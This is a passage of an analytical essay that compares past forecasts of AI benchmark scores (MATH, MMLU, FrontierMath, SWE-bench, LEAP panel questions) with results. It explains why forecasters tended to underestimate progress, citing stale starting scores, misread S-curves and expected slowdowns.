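Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made them look more overconfident about MMLU than they were. But Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit, and the 2022 MATH result was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

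Forecasts for June 2023 were better. The best MATH score under the contest's rules was 69.6%, and GPT-4 held the MMLU record. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the results fell at the 41st percentile of the MATH forecast he had published a year earlier and the 66th percentile of his MMLU forecast. The Metaculus community did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far above their range. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimates that simply combining two methods already published at the time would have given 74.2%.

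Steinhardt had also listed ways scores might improve. He expected only some of them to happen, but most did. He ranked Metaculus and himself first among the forecasters, followed by AI experts, superforecasters and Hypermind, but based this ranking on only two benchmarks.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The experts and superforecasters in that ranking came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

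The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI outcomes that later occurred. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
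| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad row is the easiest to score because it concerns a single event. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and 8.6% has a score of 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

An olympiad medal is a noisy measure of progress because the difficulty of the problems varies from year to year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that Google's specialised AlphaProof system had solved four of the six problems in 2024, including a hard one. The 2025 systems solved five but not the hardest. With a different mix of problems, gold might have come a year earlier or later. This justifies spreading a forecast over several years, but not a probability as low as 2.3%.

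The superforecasters did poorly on MATH partly because their information was out of date. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would be above 55%, although Minerva reached 50% around the time of that round. They raised their forecasts in the final round. The experts may have done better at first simply because they had heard about Minerva.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. This result covers all 38 questions, including those on renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both methods. Assuming no change would have worked very poorly for MATH. Extending a trend is more relevant to benchmarks, and there is older evidence for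 it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts' lead in the table comes from four questions on which AI progress was faster than expected, so it could reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress as much as better judgment.

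### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In the AI Digest survey, 421 respondents forecast benchmark scores about a year ahead. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, and the last column shows how many of those intervals contained the result. RE-Bench scores can go above 1. OSWorld tests everyday computer use.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
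|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Two medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. On average, 81% of the intervals contained the result, so they were about as wide as they should have been. Only about a third of respondents gave valid intervals, though, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

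The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, looks more accurate than it was because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30 points too low, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. AI Futures Project counts 138 ranked forecasters before the announcement and 275 after.

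Epoch AI thinks the later group read too much into o3. Forecasters who started from 24% also used OpenAI's own figure, while the final score came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored no more than 18.7%.

A similar problem may explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI finds slightly puzzling. Binksmith and colleagues say that o3's 71.7% didn't count under the survey's rules because the model had five attempts at each problem. The best eligible score in December 2024 was only 62%. The median forecast of 88% is 1.06 logits above 71.7%, and the actual gain from 62% was 0.95 logits. Anyone who forecast 88% by starting from o3's score was therefore nearly right about the speed of progress but started from too high a score.

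Forecasters underestimated the top Cybench score partly because their starting point was too low. The survey materials gave 35% as the best score, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If forecasters had expected the same gain in logits from 45%, their median would have been about 71% instead of 62%, which accounts for nearly half of the 20-point miss. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents also didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and that some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

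Two of the results are a little uncertain. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks untested models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

The statistical curves of Pimpale and colleagues gave nearly the same forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench as the survey did. Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Long-range beliefs therefore made little difference to the accuracy of one-year forecasts, at least within a group that mostly expected rapid progress.

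Forecasts also improve as a deadline approaches. On the Metaculus version of the FrontierMath question, the median was about 66% when 15 people had answered. The latest estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%, less than two points from the result. A platform's final estimate can therefore make its forecasters look much more accurate than they were a year earlier.

### The LEAP panel's longer forecasts

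*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts. LEAP asks about several dates at once, so short and long forecasts by the same people can be compared. In mid-2025, when the best score on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 was 19%, panellists forecast the best score at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. They also gave 25th and 75th percentile forecasts.

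| End of | Median expert | Median lower and upper quartile forecasts | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23% to 41% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% to 70% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 52% to 93% | 50% |

Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts. The 2025 result of 40.7% was just inside the experts' range. The forecasts for later years already look much too low. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 52.4% on the original problems, nearly the median forecast for the end of 2027. On the corrected problems it scored 87.7%, well above the median forecast for 2030.

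The panel did even worse on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the experts' median forecast was a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

That miss was only three problems on a set of 15, since a forecast of 14% is about two problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a commenter under the institute's post, the four leading models had solved one problem each when the question opened. Together they had solved three different problems, so pooling their answers gave 20%, already more than the median expert expected from the best single model in 2026.

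One LEAP forecast concerns ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters on questions about future events. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, according to a February 2026 summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The 2028 forecast could still prove right, since a statistical tie does not show that AI has beaten the superforecasters' score.

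### Todd's review, and the FrontierMath figure in it

Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

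Todd's clearest example is FrontierMath. He writes that he forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, whereas the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But LEAP's published question covered the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so the 32% was probably a forecast for the end of 2025. If so, it was only about 9 points too low.

The forecast predates the correction, but the 94% is almost certainly a version 2 score, because even a perfect solver would have scored only about 57% on the original answer keys. The 40% at the end of 2025 is a version 1 score, so part of the rise to 94% comes from the corrections. GPT-5.5's score went up by a factor of 1.65 when Epoch AI replaced the old problems. Multiplying the end-of-2025 record by the same factor gives about 67%. By this rough estimate, better models and better answer keys each account for half of the 53-point rise.

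Todd's conclusion holds after the adjustment. Forecasters in 2025 thought nearly all the answer keys were correct, so the corrected test is closer to what they had in mind, and a score of 94% on it is still years ahead of the LEAP median forecasts.

The same adjustment for wrong answer keys makes the AI Digest survey look less accurate, with a forecast that may have been moderately too low. On corrected problems, o3's starting score would have been about 40%. Forecasters who expected the same gain in logits would then have predicted about 58% for the end of 2025, nearly 10 points below the adjusted result of 67%.

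Any review written in 2026 will also find more forecasts that underestimated progress than overestimated it. A forecast of 75% for 2030 is proven too low as soon as a model passes 75%, but nobody can show that a forecast of 99% was too high until 2030. The persuasion tournament avoids this bias because its results cover questions whose dates have passed.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

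The wording of a question can change people's forecasts of the same event. AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, words its questions in two ways. Some respondents give the year by which they think an event has a certain chance of happening, such as 50%. Others give the chance that it will happen within a certain number of years.

Researchers in a 2016 survey gave inconsistent forecasts depending on how they were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Asking for a year may lead people to assume the event will happen, while asking for a probability may prompt them to think of reasons it won't.

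On the invented benchmark, the median crossing date was 21 months away, with a standard deviation of 6 months. If asking for a probability had the same effect there, forecasters would give a 30% chance of a crossing by month 21. With the same spread, the change in wording would move the median three months later, to about month 24, which is enough to change which release looks most likely to be first.

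Nobody knows whether the effect is this large for benchmark questions, which are more concrete and much closer in time. It also can't explain the olympiad miss, since the tournament asked for the year in which AI would win gold. A forecaster can check for the effect by answering the question both ways. If the answers differ, there is reason to lean towards the earlier date, because recent forecasts have tended to be too late.

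Long-range surveys are also unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for high-level machine intelligence in one large survey was 2047, which differed by 13 years from the result a year earlier. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

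### Why some forecasts were good and others too slow

Forecasters can misjudge the rate of progress even over a short horizon, but the resulting error is larger for distant dates. A forecaster who assumes half the true rate will expect a one-year wait to last two years and a three-year wait to last six. This may explain why the AI Digest survey did fairly well one year ahead, while LEAP's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were far too slow. However, the 2021 MATH forecast covered less than a year and was one of the worst, and the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2026 failed almost immediately.

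The choice of participants explains some of the difference. In the tournament, AI experts gave what happened more than twice the probability that superforecasters did, and the public has expected slower progress than either group. But LEAP's experts weren't clearly more cautious about 2025 than AI Digest's enthusiasts. The median LEAP expert expected a gain of 0.65 logits in about half a year, starting from 19%, while the median AI Digest respondent expected 0.75 logits in a full year, starting from 24%. The LEAP forecast was lower mainly because it started from Epoch AI's lower measurement.

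Todd's explanation fits more of the cases. He says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. People who think in percentage points see almost no progress at the bottom of an S-curve, so they expect little more. The table compares forecast and actual gains in logits, ordered by the forecasters' starting score.

| Forecast | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain (logits) | Actual gain (logits) |
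|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, before o3 | 2% | about 10% | 40.7% | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 6.7% | 14% | at least 33% | 0.8 | at least 1.9 |
| MATH, 2021 contest | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | about 50% | 40.7% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

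In all three cases that started below 10%, forecasters expected less than half of the gain that followed. From higher starting points, they overestimated some gains and underestimated others. The two FrontierMath rows are especially informative because they come from the same survey and the same few weeks. However, there are only seven forecasts, and a single release caused most of the gain in each of the three low-scoring cases. Forecasters may have misjudged the curve of progress or given too little weight to sudden jumps.

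LEAP's experts forecast 75% for the end of 2030, though a straight line through their medians for 2025 and 2027 reaches 91% by then, so misreading the curve can't explain their later dates. They expected the best score to rise by 0.5 logits a year up to 2027 and 0.3 a year after that, but between April and December 2025 it rose at a rate of about 1.5 logits a year.

Some panellists expected a slowdown because they misjudged where the benchmark was on its S-curve. One wrote that "we are now approaching the flat/end point portion of the S-Curve", but the best score was then 19%, and an S-curve is steepest around the middle. Others doubted that language models could do creative mathematics at all, that enough good training data existed, or that companies would keep caring about the benchmark. These doubts were reasonable in mid-2025, but progress continued over the following year.

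Todd also blames his errors on expecting a partial return to the older, slower trend. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two rates. The same expectation probably explains part of the LEAP error. The old rate was about half the new one, which would mean about 0.8 logits a year on FrontierMath. At that pace the best score would have risen from 40.7% to 75% by late 2027, three years before the median expert's date. The experts must therefore have predicted progress even slower than the old trend, whether because they expected a hard limit or because they were generally cautious.

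The best-supported explanation is that forecasters started from the wrong score, underestimated how much low scores would rise, and assumed a slowdown that didn't come. Arithmetic can fix the first two errors, but the third is a judgment about the future that could still be right for some later benchmark.

### The missing evidence on named generations

None of these exercises included a question about which model generation would be first, so their results don't measure how well people can predict, for example, whether GPT-7 will solve a particular test before any rival does.

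The available evidence comes from single questions, such as Wildeford's accurate forecast of GPT-5's time horizon and the Manifold market on OpenAI's next major model and GPQA. Neither was about which model would solve a benchmark first, and two cases are too few to measure anyone's accuracy. The closing price of 0.1% in the market on GPT-5 and Humanity's Last Exam is even less useful, because it doesn't show what traders believed months earlier.

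A proper test would need many more cases. If events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen only half the time, it would take about 25 independent questions for that 20-point error to reach twice its standard error. OpenAI has released only two new headline generations since GPT-4. Asking about many benchmarks for each generation would produce more questions, but one unexpectedly strong or late model would affect most of them, so 25 questions about GPT-7 would provide much less evidence than 25 independent ones.
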